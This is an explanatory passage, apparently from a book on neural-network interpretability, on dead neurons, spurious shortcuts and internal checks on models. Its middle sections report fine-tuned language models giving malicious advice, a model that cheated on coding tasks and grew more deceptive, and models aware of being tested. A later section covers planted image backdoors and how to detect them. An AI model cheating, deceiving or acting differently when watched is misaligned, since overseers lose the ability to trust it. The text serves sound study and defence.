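The drop from 18.1% to 16.5% amounts to about 800 of the 50,000 validation photographs, which were not among the training examples. The filters may not account for the whole drop, because the new model also had denser connections between its middle layers. Enlarging those layers, a change not based on any visible fault, lowered the error rate by another 0.5 percentage points.

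The pictures also showed that a few first-layer filters grew during training until they dominated the others. Zeiler and Fergus responded by scaling down any filter whose typical weight size exceeded a set limit. They call this step crucial but give no separate accuracy figure for it.

### How a neuron dies

A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs on which it fires. When its weighted sum is negative, it outputs zero, and slightly different weights would also give zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so the input doesn't change the neuron's weights. If the sum is negative for every training input, the neuron usually stays inactive permanently.

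One oversized training step can stop a neuron from firing on any input. Suppose a neuron has a single input between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, and that on an input of 0.4 the gradient is 0.4 for the weight and 1.0 for the bias. Training subtracts each gradient multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight becomes 0.496 and the bias 0.09, so the neuron still fires. With a learning rate of 1, the weight becomes 0.1 and the bias −0.9, so the weighted input plus the bias is never more than −0.8 and the neuron cannot fire.

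*Synaptic Stripping* (2023) describes large updates like this one as perhaps the most common cause of dead neurons. Many engineers start with a high learning rate and lower it during training, so neurons die early and stay dead even once the rate is safe. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) also lists large negative biases as a cause, and recommends lower learning rates and carefully scaled starting weights.

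But a dead neuron doesn't always point to a bad setting. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, found that neurons can die no matter how an engineer chooses the starting weights. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) linked some deaths to momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next, but described the underlying cause as not yet understood.

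A few silent neurons are weak evidence of a mistake. A large or growing share is a better reason to check the learning rate, the biases and the starting weights. In the extreme case, an entire network is dead before training begins. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) cites theoretical work in which this becomes almost certain as a network grows deeper. Such a network can't learn at all, so people can notice the fault without inspecting its units.

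### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from the rewards that its own actions bring. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many neurons fall silent in such networks. They gave each neuron a score:

score = (neuron's average absolute activation) / (mean of these averages across the layer)

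A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If the layer's mean is 2.0 and a neuron averages 0.04, its score is 0.02. That neuron is dormant at thresholds of 0.025 and 0.1, both of which the team used. At a threshold of zero, only neurons that never activate are dormant.

The share of completely silent neurons rose steadily while a standard method called DQN learned to play two Atari games. Sokar and colleagues suspected the way DQN defines a correct output. Its training target is not a fixed label:

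target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value of the next situation)

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The estimate comes from a slightly older copy of the network, so the target changes as the network learns.

To test this explanation, the team trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons fell during training with ordinary labels, but rose when the team shuffled the labels from time to time, with a sharp increase at each shuffle. The team then trained game-playing networks on a fixed set of recorded games, so the inputs did not change. Dormant neurons still accumulated, but they declined when the team also fixed the targets. Moving targets therefore seem to be the main cause. Dormant neurons also became more common with more training updates per step of play, which engineers can choose.

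Removing the dormant neurons did not lower the networks' scores, so they were not causing wrong moves. The harm appeared when the network had to learn something new. The team trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a better player, and that network got worse, while a freshly initialised one kept improving. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy, since the two networks differed in all their weights.

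An intervention called ReDo provides stronger evidence. At regular intervals, it gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's output hardly changes at first. Across 17 Atari games, networks with ReDo had fewer dormant neurons and higher scores. They also avoided the collapse in performance that otherwise occurred with more updates per step.

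### A latent for morally questionable characters

Bad training data can also have detectable effects on a network's units. Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that further training (fine-tuning) on insecure code made a language model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. The team worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o and does not publish its weights, so the results are self-reported.

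The team had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with separate sets of correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct answers had no such effect. The team measured misalignment by having a second model grade replies to 44 prompts. A reply counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

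They then applied model diffing. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning. For each latent, they calculated

change = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

The team averaged the changes over nine models fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most. A rise doesn't show that a latent affects behaviour (OpenAI later found attribution a better guide), so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of replies became incoherent. They then selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment and read their exemplars to find out what each latent represented.

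The most influential latent, which had shown the tenth-largest rise, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include a German fighter pilot joking about spraying a crowd with gunfire, a schemer in fan fiction, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. OpenAI named it the "misaligned persona" latent. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of satirical bad advice.

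Raising the misaligned persona latent made the original GPT-4o give misaligned replies. Lowering it almost eliminated misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code and reduced it less in the one fine-tuned on bad legal information. Since the effect appeared in both directions, the latent very likely contributes to the behaviour. But it doesn't account for everything that changed. Raising it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas raising one of the sarcasm latents did.

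Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Imitating malicious people makes the model more likely to give wrong advice, so fine-tuning it on wrong advice strengthens the imitation, which then affects its replies on other subjects.

### How much bad data does it take?

The team also varied the share of wrong answers in a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples.

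| Fine-tuning data | Latent rises substantially | Misalignment score rises above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% wrong | 25% wrong |
| Insecure code | 5% wrong | 75% wrong |

The latent reacted to about 300 bad examples, while the behavioural test needed about 1,500 for health advice and 4,500 for code. In a separate experiment, the latent became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

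These results suggest that the latent could provide an early warning, but Wang and colleagues had put the wrong answers into the data themselves, and they chose the latent by studying models they knew were misaligned. Someone checking an unfamiliar dataset would not know which of the 2.1 million latents to watch. The team tested part of this problem by ranking latents on the fine-tuning examples alone, without the 44 prompts. The misaligned persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person reading those 100 descriptions might well become suspicious, but the team did not test whether the influential latents could be identified without a prior example of the bad behaviour.

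Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring its misalignment score down to about zero. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead brought the score down to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining on correct data from the affected subject seems to be the more complete remedy.

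### Latents that fell after fine-tuning

A search only for latents whose activations rise will miss those that training has suppressed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activations had fallen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of the influential ones related to answering questions or giving advice.

The latent whose activation had fallen most responds to instructional and explanatory text. It also responds more strongly than any other latent to a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Raising its activation again brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while raising any of the other helpful latents made the replies less coherent.

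Lowering these latents in the original model had a much smaller effect. OpenAI concluded that the misaligned persona latents drive the bad behaviour, while the assistant latents protect against it. But raising a latent doesn't exactly reverse fine-tuning, so reducing the misalignment that way doesn't prove that the latent's decline caused it. In this study, too, OpenAI was reporting on its own model.

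### Similar latents in open models

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), from a research programme run by Anthropic, partly replicated OpenAI's result in both. The researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and recorded its average activations just before it began to reply. Subtracting the original model's averages gave a direction of change, Δ. They compared this with each latent's direction d:

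similarity = (Δ · d) / (length of Δ × length of d)

A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers picked ten latents that seemed relevant to misalignment from the 200 most similar in one layer. In Llama, the ten included latents for evil personas, psychological manipulation and scams, with similarities of only 0.08 to 0.13. In Qwen, they included latents for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

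Setting the ten latents to zero significantly reduced the rate of misaligned replies in both models without making the replies incoherent. The rate did not fall to zero, so other parts of the models must also contribute. The choice of latents was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents in Llama were the same every time, including the ten set to zero.

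However, many of these latents also rose after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though usually by less. The size of this rise surprised the researchers. An alarm triggered by any rise in a villain latent would therefore probably flag good data too, unless engineers compared the rise with that in a model trained on harmless data.

### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, came across errors in CoLA, an established dataset that they had not created. It contains English sentences, each labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76 against the labels. But when the team read the sentences labelled "grammatical" on which the latent fired, many of them looked ungrammatical.

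Three language models judged 1,000 random sentences from CoLA, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. By this standard, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong. That figure is uncertain because the language models could be wrong too, and an earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement with the labels.

Simpler methods found the same kind of error. The team trained a logistic regression, which adds up a layer's activations with learned weights and turns the total into a probability. It flagged sentences labeled "grammatical", most of which were ungrammatical. So the team didn't need the SAE to find these errors, even though it came first.

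The latent was right on more of the mislabelled sentences than the logistic regression, but both had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. For example, suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and two classifiers are each right on 75% of the sentences. If the first is right on 60% of the mislabelled sentences, it must be right on 80% of the rest. If the second is right on only 20% of the mislabelled sentences, it must be right on about 93% of the rest. Someone using the latent to clean the dataset would therefore have to check more false alarms.

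The team found a different fault in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that fires mainly on full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A classifier could therefore succeed without learning anything about style. Logistic regression again led to the same conclusion, since it responded most strongly to punctuation when the team ran it on other text. Kantamneni and colleagues still see a practical advantage in latents, because existing tools can describe them automatically.

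### Developers' inspections before release

Some developers now inspect internal units while preparing a model for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 reports several such checks. A system card is a developer's own account of a model's abilities and safety, and outsiders can't examine the activations behind these findings.

During training, Anthropic monitored SAE latents related to suspicion of being tested. One class of these latents fired for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from faulty tasks. In one, the model had to use a database that nobody had set up. In another, it had to prove a statement that it judged false because the statement failed for n = 0 and n = 1. The latents also fired in a task meant to discourage flattery, where the model had to continue a long, increasingly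 emotional conversation that the developers had supplied.

An engineer can repair an empty database or remove an unprovable theorem, so this kind of alert is useful even if the latents have nothing to do with databases or theorems. But the model's suspicion typically also appeared in its written reasoning, so searching that text might have found many of the same tasks without an SAE.

Anthropic also traced a behaviour it calls answer thrashing to incorrect reward labels. While solving a geometry problem, the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48, and its reasoning became agitated. 24 was correct, but training had mistakenly given 48 a higher reward. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with incorrect reward labels.

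In this case, the model's behaviour revealed the problem first, and the internal evidence helped to explain it. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which shows how units influence one another and the output, to trace the answer "48" back to a unit that promotes it. That unit was already active while the model was reading the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The evidence comes from a single transcript.

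A latent for panic and anxiety was also active in cases of answer thrashing. It would be a poor detector of wrong labels, because it fired during many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress. Anthropic discussed answer thrashing again in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Model diffing between stages of training found mostly intended changes in Opus 4.6. For example, latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. Anthropic reports no particularly concerning pattern, although a latent for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across a wide range of tests. The same kind of inspection had found a clearer warning sign in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5: a dramatic increase in awareness of being tested. This is a concern because a model that recognises a safety test may behave differently in ordinary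 use.

Internal units can also explain a fault without revealing the training error that caused it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. One user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. A latent for Russia had begun to fire at the word "next", before the prompt mentioned vodka. In all five transcripts that Anthropic examined, the model had internally represented the other language long before it replied. This shows that the model had guessed the user's native language, but Anthropic does not identify what in the training led it to reply in that language.

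## How do internal units expose shortcuts?

A person can usually spot a wrong label by looking at the picture, but a network can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct. Researchers therefore look inside the network for a unit that strongly raises the score of a class but whose exemplars show something that isn't part of that class. The grass unit in the toy cow detector is a simple example.

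To identify a shortcut, researchers need to know both what activates a neuron and which class scores it raises. A neuron that fires on grass and raises only the score for "lawn" is no cause for concern, and neither is one that fires on udders and raises the score for "cow".

Engineers at Google published an early example in 2015. They used feature visualisation to generate pictures that raised an image classifier's score for one label at a time. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with an arm attached. The engineers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. The pictures could not show whether the network would label an arm alone as "dumbbell", and the problem was found only because someone looked at that class. Later studies searched all of ImageNet and tested some of the cues in isolation.

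### Core and spurious neurons

The last hidden layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so checking each one against ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about two million judgements. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, reduced this number by ranking the neurons by how much each one adds to a class's score:

importance = (neuron's average activation on pictures the network assigns to the class) × (weight from the neuron to the class)

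Singla and Feizi ranked neurons by average activation multiplied by weight. A neuron with an average activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3 scores 0.6, so it ranks above one with an average of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, which scores 0.4. An earlier method ranked neurons by their correlation with errors, much as suspiciousness scores do. Singla and Feizi avoided this because a network may use a shortcut to classify every picture of a class correctly, which leaves no errors to correlate with.

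The five most important neurons for each of 232 classes gave 1,160 pairs of a neuron and a class. Five people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each pair. They saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most, heat maps of where it fired, and copies of the pictures altered to excite it further. The altered copies helped when a heat map covered two things. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

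The workers then said whether the neuron responded to part of the main object, to a separate object or to the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi called the neuron spurious for that class. Otherwise, they called it core. By this standard, 160 of the 1,160 pairs were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious neuron. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

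Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes. They found 630 spurious neuron-class pairs out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski" but core for "volcano" and "valley". The same neuron can therefore be a shortcut for one class and good evidence for another.

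Five exemplars are a small sample, so the team had workers compare heat maps from the 260 training pictures of each class on which the neuron fired most. For 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious pairs, most workers said that the neuron responded to the same thing throughout. Roughly one spurious label in eight may therefore rest on exemplars that don't represent the neuron well.

### Does the network depend on the cue?

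Singla and Feizi tested this by adding noise to parts of the pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of their pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise over any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise over any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points, so the network evidently relied more on the water than on the duck.

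Drakes were an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise over some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise over some core region. This test is lenient, because a class with several regions of each kind needs only one such pair to pass. Averaged over the classes, noise did about as much damage in core regions as in spurious ones in all four networks compared.

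Both studies took their neurons from a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to cause errors. Feature visualisation produces much clearer pictures in such networks, but Singla and colleagues later found that this kind of training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious regions. Some of the shortcuts in the robust network may therefore be weaker in the ordinary networks that people use, so each one needs checking there.

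Adding noise also can't show whether a cue is enough on its own to produce the label, only that the network does worse when the cue is damaged. To find out whether the network would label an empty pond as a drake, an engineer has to test it on a picture of one.

### Separating the cues within a class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for cues that trigger a label on their own, which they call harmful cues. They also analyzed combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. For each training picture of a class, they listed how much each of the 2,048 neurons contributed to the class's score. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures clearly show a bird feeder. Those pictures differ from the rest in a consistent way, so one component can capture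 the feeder separately from the bird.

The class score is then a constant plus one number for each component:

score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …

αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (c − c̄))

Here vₗ is the component's direction, c is the picture's list of contributions, and c̄ is the class average. Suppose there are only two neurons, the component's direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the picture's contributions are 2.0 and 1.5 above average. Then vₗ · (c − c̄) is 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5, the entries of the direction sum to 1.4, and α is 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5. This means that whatever the component responds to has added 3.5 to the score.

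For each class, the team took the 128 components that varied most and generated a picture for each, starting from a plain grey image. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. If one of these pictures for a bird class shows a feeder but no bird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce the label.

A machine learning researcher then judged the ten components using the generated picture, five training pictures and heat maps. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if all three pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and identified 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

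This is fewer than the 630 pairs in 357 classes that Singla and colleagues reported, as one would expect from stricter criteria. But the component search also found shortcuts that the neuron search had missed, including feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set from 100 of their classes. The neuron search had found no spurious neuron for 46 of these, including "dumbbell".

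One reason is that a class's five most important neurons often respond to the same thing. For "badger", three of the five had the same top five pictures. For "groom", four of the five responded to much the same thing, yet the crowd workers had judged three of them spurious and one core. Components are directions at right angles to one another, so they overlap less. In the same network, they separated the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees in the pictures of grooms.

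### A feeder without a hummingbird

To test the cues on their own, Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million photographs for pictures with a high α. They collected 75 pictures for each of 100 cues, and two people confirmed that each picture showed the cue without the class object. One classifier labelled all 75 pictures for "puck" as pucks, although they showed ice hockey players and the edge of the rink. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, the share labelled as quills was 71% according to the study's text and 76% according to a caption.

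These percentages overstate how often the cues mislead a network, because the team accepted only pictures that at least two of four classifiers had already got wrong. In a smaller test that avoids this problem, the team picked ten pictures for each of three cues without consulting any network, then counted how many the robust ResNet-50 mislabelled. They counted again after removing the spurious components' positive contributions to the score, a form of ablation.

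| Class | What the pictures show | Labelled as the class | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder, no bird | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gondola | Buildings or a canal, no gondola | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Flagpole | US flag, no pole | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The cue alone produced the wrong label in 21 of 30 pictures, and ablation reduced this to 7. The sample is small, and the team already knew that the three classes were affected, but the result is good evidence that the components helped cause the mistakes. Ablating the components in all the affected classes lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the correct answers lost had been right for the wrong reason, as in hockey pictures where the puck was not visible.

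Neuhaus and colleagues also measured how well networks separate cue-only pictures from real examples of the class, using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a network gives a real example a higher probability for the class than it gives a cue-only picture. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.63. ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network, averaged 0.80 when trained on ImageNet alone. A version first trained on a larger collection, with 21,000 classes, averaged 0.91. The larger collection has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, so a network trained on it learns to tell flags from flagpoles and bird feeders from hummingbirds.

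The quill result came from this second version of ConvNeXt-L, which had an AUROC of 0.93 for that class. The model gave real quills even higher probabilities than handwriting, but it labelled most of the handwriting "quill". A high AUROC therefore doesn't rule out a harmful shortcut.

The ordinary ImageNet test would not reveal the feeder problem, because its pictures of feeders also show hummingbirds. But when two classes share a cue, such as jets of water, the test can reveal it. Jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the networks mislabelled many fountains as fireboats.

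Hospitals have had the same problem with test data from a familiar source. Singla and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and it did poorly at new hospitals. They also cite a 2021 study of a COVID-19 detection network that relied on text markers on the scans. Heat maps suit these cues because they occupy a particular spot in the picture. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues that have no such location, such as gender and race.

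### Inputs between the extremes

The searches described so far mostly relied on the inputs that activate a unit most. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) argued that inputs that activate it moderately can reveal more. They trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart, using pictures in which squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

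The six pictures with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares in various positions, with no sign that position mattered. But of six random pictures with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, where the network had learned to associate position with squares, and two were squares elsewhere. These exceptions have scores near the middle because their shape and position push the score in opposite directions, whereas the score is high or low when the two agree.

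The cow detector shows the same pattern. Its scores closest to zero come from its two kinds of mistake, cows on sand and empty meadows. An engineer who looked only at the top exemplars would see cows on grass and might name the output "cow" without suspecting a problem.

The team turned this into a procedure for real photographs. For each class, they kept only the training pictures with a score near zero. They checked the labels with a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and set aside any picture whose label contradicted the model's answer. They clustered the remaining pictures by their activations in the last hidden layer, and a person looked through each cluster for a reason the network's prediction was uncertain.

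One dataset, CelebA, contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to classify whether the person is blond. Only 1% of the training pictures show blond men. The middle of the range split into three clusters: people with hair between brown and blond, pictures with oddities such as poor lighting, and blond people with short hair and features associated with men. The first two are understandable reasons for a low score, but the third suggests that the network uses gender as a shortcut.

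To check whether they had found the right pictures, O'Mahony and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on a balanced selection of them. They did the same for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on whichever combination it handles worst, such as blond men.

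| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

GEORGE, an earlier method that also needs no gender or background labels, clusters all the training pictures and reached only 76.2% and 53.7% on the worst groups. So restricting the search to the middle range seems to help, because it removes most of the ordinary pictures that would hide the exceptions.

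The procedure might not work on an unfamiliar dataset. The team increased the number of clusters until a pattern emerged, and researchers had already studied the shortcuts in both datasets for years. Someone who didn't know about the shortcuts might have stopped at a different number of clusters, or seen nothing unusual in a group of short-haired people.

### From mistakes back to neurons

If the network does make mistakes, an engineer can work backwards from them. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, start with a misclassified picture and look for the smallest change to the last hidden layer that would correct the answer. They add a list of adjustments ω, one for each neuron, and choose ω to minimise

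loss = (error on the correct label) + 0.1 × |ω|₁ + 0.01 × |ω|₂

The two penalties favour small adjustments to few neurons. A negative adjustment means a neuron was too active for the correct answer, and a positive one means it was not active enough. Ju and colleagues take the five top-ranked neurons for each mistake and count how often each neuron recurs across all the mistakes in a class. A neuron that recurs in most of the mistakes suggests a general fault, whereas one that ranks highly for a single picture may just reflect an odd background.

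Ju and colleagues then generate a picture of what the neuron responds to within a particular class. They extend feature visualisation by also optimising the picture to raise the score for the class, and by using CLIP to keep it recognisable as that class. For a polysemantic neuron, ordinary feature visualisation tends to blend the meanings into one confusing image, while this method produces a separate picture for each. Eight computer vision practitioners chose its pictures as the easiest to understand 80% of the time. But a picture that is easy to understand can still be inaccurate, because the optimisation would add typical features of the class even if the neuron ignored them. Ju and colleagues reduce this risk by masking the regions where the neuron hardly fires.

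In a classifier of 102 kinds of flower, researchers looked at the top 30 neurons for the class with the lowest accuracy and picked three that seemed unrelated to that class. They report that one neuron in this classifier responded to a watermark found in pictures of sweet peas. After they retrained the last layer to rely less on the three neurons, accuracy on the worst class rose from 33% to 58%, while overall accuracy fell from 84.7% to 84.3%. The gain may come from only a few pictures, since some classes in this dataset have only 40, including those used for training.

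The result was weaker on Waterbirds, where the team knew what the shortcut was. They viewed 30 neurons, identified six that responded to water or forest, and reduced their influence. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 66.0% to 68.4%, or to 72.4% with a different rule for when to stop training. O'Mahony and colleagues gained 19 points on the same task with a similar network. The six neurons were enough to reveal the shortcut, but reducing their influence apparently did not remove it, likely because many of the other 2,042 neurons also carried information about the background.

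### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Language models can use words as shortcuts. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to predict whether a text described a professor or a nurse. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either one. Their method for correcting the classifier is called SHIFT.

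SHIFT first ranks the SAE latents by attribution. A person then reads text examples that activate the most influential latents and decides which latents are irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a latent for feminine pronouns, which should not matter to whether someone is a nurse. Finally, the researchers ablate the irrelevant latents. They need texts about male nurses or female professors only to test the result.

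The table gives results on texts in which gender and profession are unrelated. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons ablated instead of latents | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
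| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The original classifier was mostly a gender detector. If the four groups are equally large, its figures work out to about 99% accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and about 25% on female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, the same calculation gives about 93% and 85%. The classifier went from mostly wrong to mostly right on the second pair of groups because a person had recognised certain latents as irrelevant.

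The comparison with neurons is less informative than it looks, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry in the model's activation vectors, including those in the residual stream. Results from Arora and colleagues suggest that choices like this make neurons look worse than they are.

SHIFT was also tested under favourable conditions. The language model had only 70 million weights, and the researchers had created the shortcut themselves. Marks and colleagues correctly say that the procedure doesn't require knowing the unwanted cue in advance, but gender is an easy cue to recognise. A latent for words like "caring" would be harder to judge, because it might reflect the work of nursing or a stereotype about women. Their SAEs also failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in the activations, which a person who reads only latents can't inspect.

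### Backdoors as planted shortcuts

An attacker can plant a shortcut, known as a backdoor. For example, they might add a small yellow square to some training pictures of road signs and label them all "speed limit". The trained network then works normally on ordinary signs, but mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when someone sticks a yellow square on it. A backdoor is harder to find from exemplars than a natural shortcut, because a defender's clean pictures contain no yellow squares and may never strongly activate the responsible neuron.

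Artificial Brain Stimulation avoids the need for exemplars by exciting neurons directly. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) feed the network an ordinary picture, set one neuron to a series of levels, and record how every output changes. A neuron that an attacker has compromised sharply raises the score of one label whatever the picture shows, whereas a neuron for round shapes might slightly raise the scores of several round signs. Liu and colleagues report that the method detected over 90% of the backdoored networks in most test settings, using only one clean picture per label. An older method, Neural Cleanse, needed many pictures and worked well only on small triggers.

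A jump in one output is suspicious, but a sound neuron can cause one too. For example, forcing a neuron that detects zebra stripes to an extreme value may raise the "zebra" output on any picture. The second step of the method in *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* therefore uses optimisation to reconstruct a trigger that would excite the suspect neuron. If stamping a small patch on unrelated pictures makes the network classify nearly all of them as "speed limit", the defender has evidence of a backdoor. For more complex triggers, the paper proposes a further comparison to distinguish an injected trigger's features from the natural features of a class.

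Stimulating one neuron at a time can miss a backdoor whose trigger works through many neurons together. Suppose the label "speed limit" needs 12 extra points to become the model's answer for a picture of a stop sign. If the backdoor runs through a single neuron that can add 20 points, stimulating that neuron changes the answer and reveals the backdoor. If it runs through 20 neurons that can add 1 point each, the full trigger still adds 20 points, but stimulating any one of them adds too little to change the answer. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, because a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion groups of three.

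Another way to find backdoors is to look for unusual peaks in a neuron's activation map. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) found that backdoors distort a map's largest value more than its overall magnitude. Suppose a trigger patch produces an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, while an ordinary object produces activations of 3 at 20 positions. The patch's total is smaller (10 against 60), but its peak is more than three times as high. When Cheng and colleagues removed neurons based on such peaks, attacks succeeded less often and accuracy on clean pictures remained high, so the removed neurons probably carried the trigger's signal. A trigger that changes the whole picture slightly, such as a faint tint, might not produce such a peak.

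## When did an apparent defect turn out to be benign?

Cheng and colleagues removed backdoors by removing neurons with unusually high peak activations. In a language model, the same rule would remove neurons that the model relies on in nearly every text. Polysemanticity explains some false alarms. In others, the neuron may do a job nobody had thought of, or the observer may have misread the input. Some activations help almost everywhere and do harm only in rare cases, and others look odd only because of the tool that measured them.

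### Latents that fire on a third of all tokens

The penalty in a sparse autoencoder is supposed to keep nearly all latents inactive on any given token, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these dense latents were noise from the training procedure, and some added an extra penalty to get rid of them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training creates dense latents by itself. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training alone created dense latents, the new SAE should have learned more of them, but it learned almost none. As a control, they removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents instead, and the new SAE learned dense latents again. The results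 were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

The dense latents therefore reflect something real in the residual stream. Retraining can't show whether the model uses it, because a network can carry information that never affects its output. The team then sorted the dense latents into six groups, using an automatic test for each.

| Group | What the latent tracks | Test for membership |
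|---|---|---|
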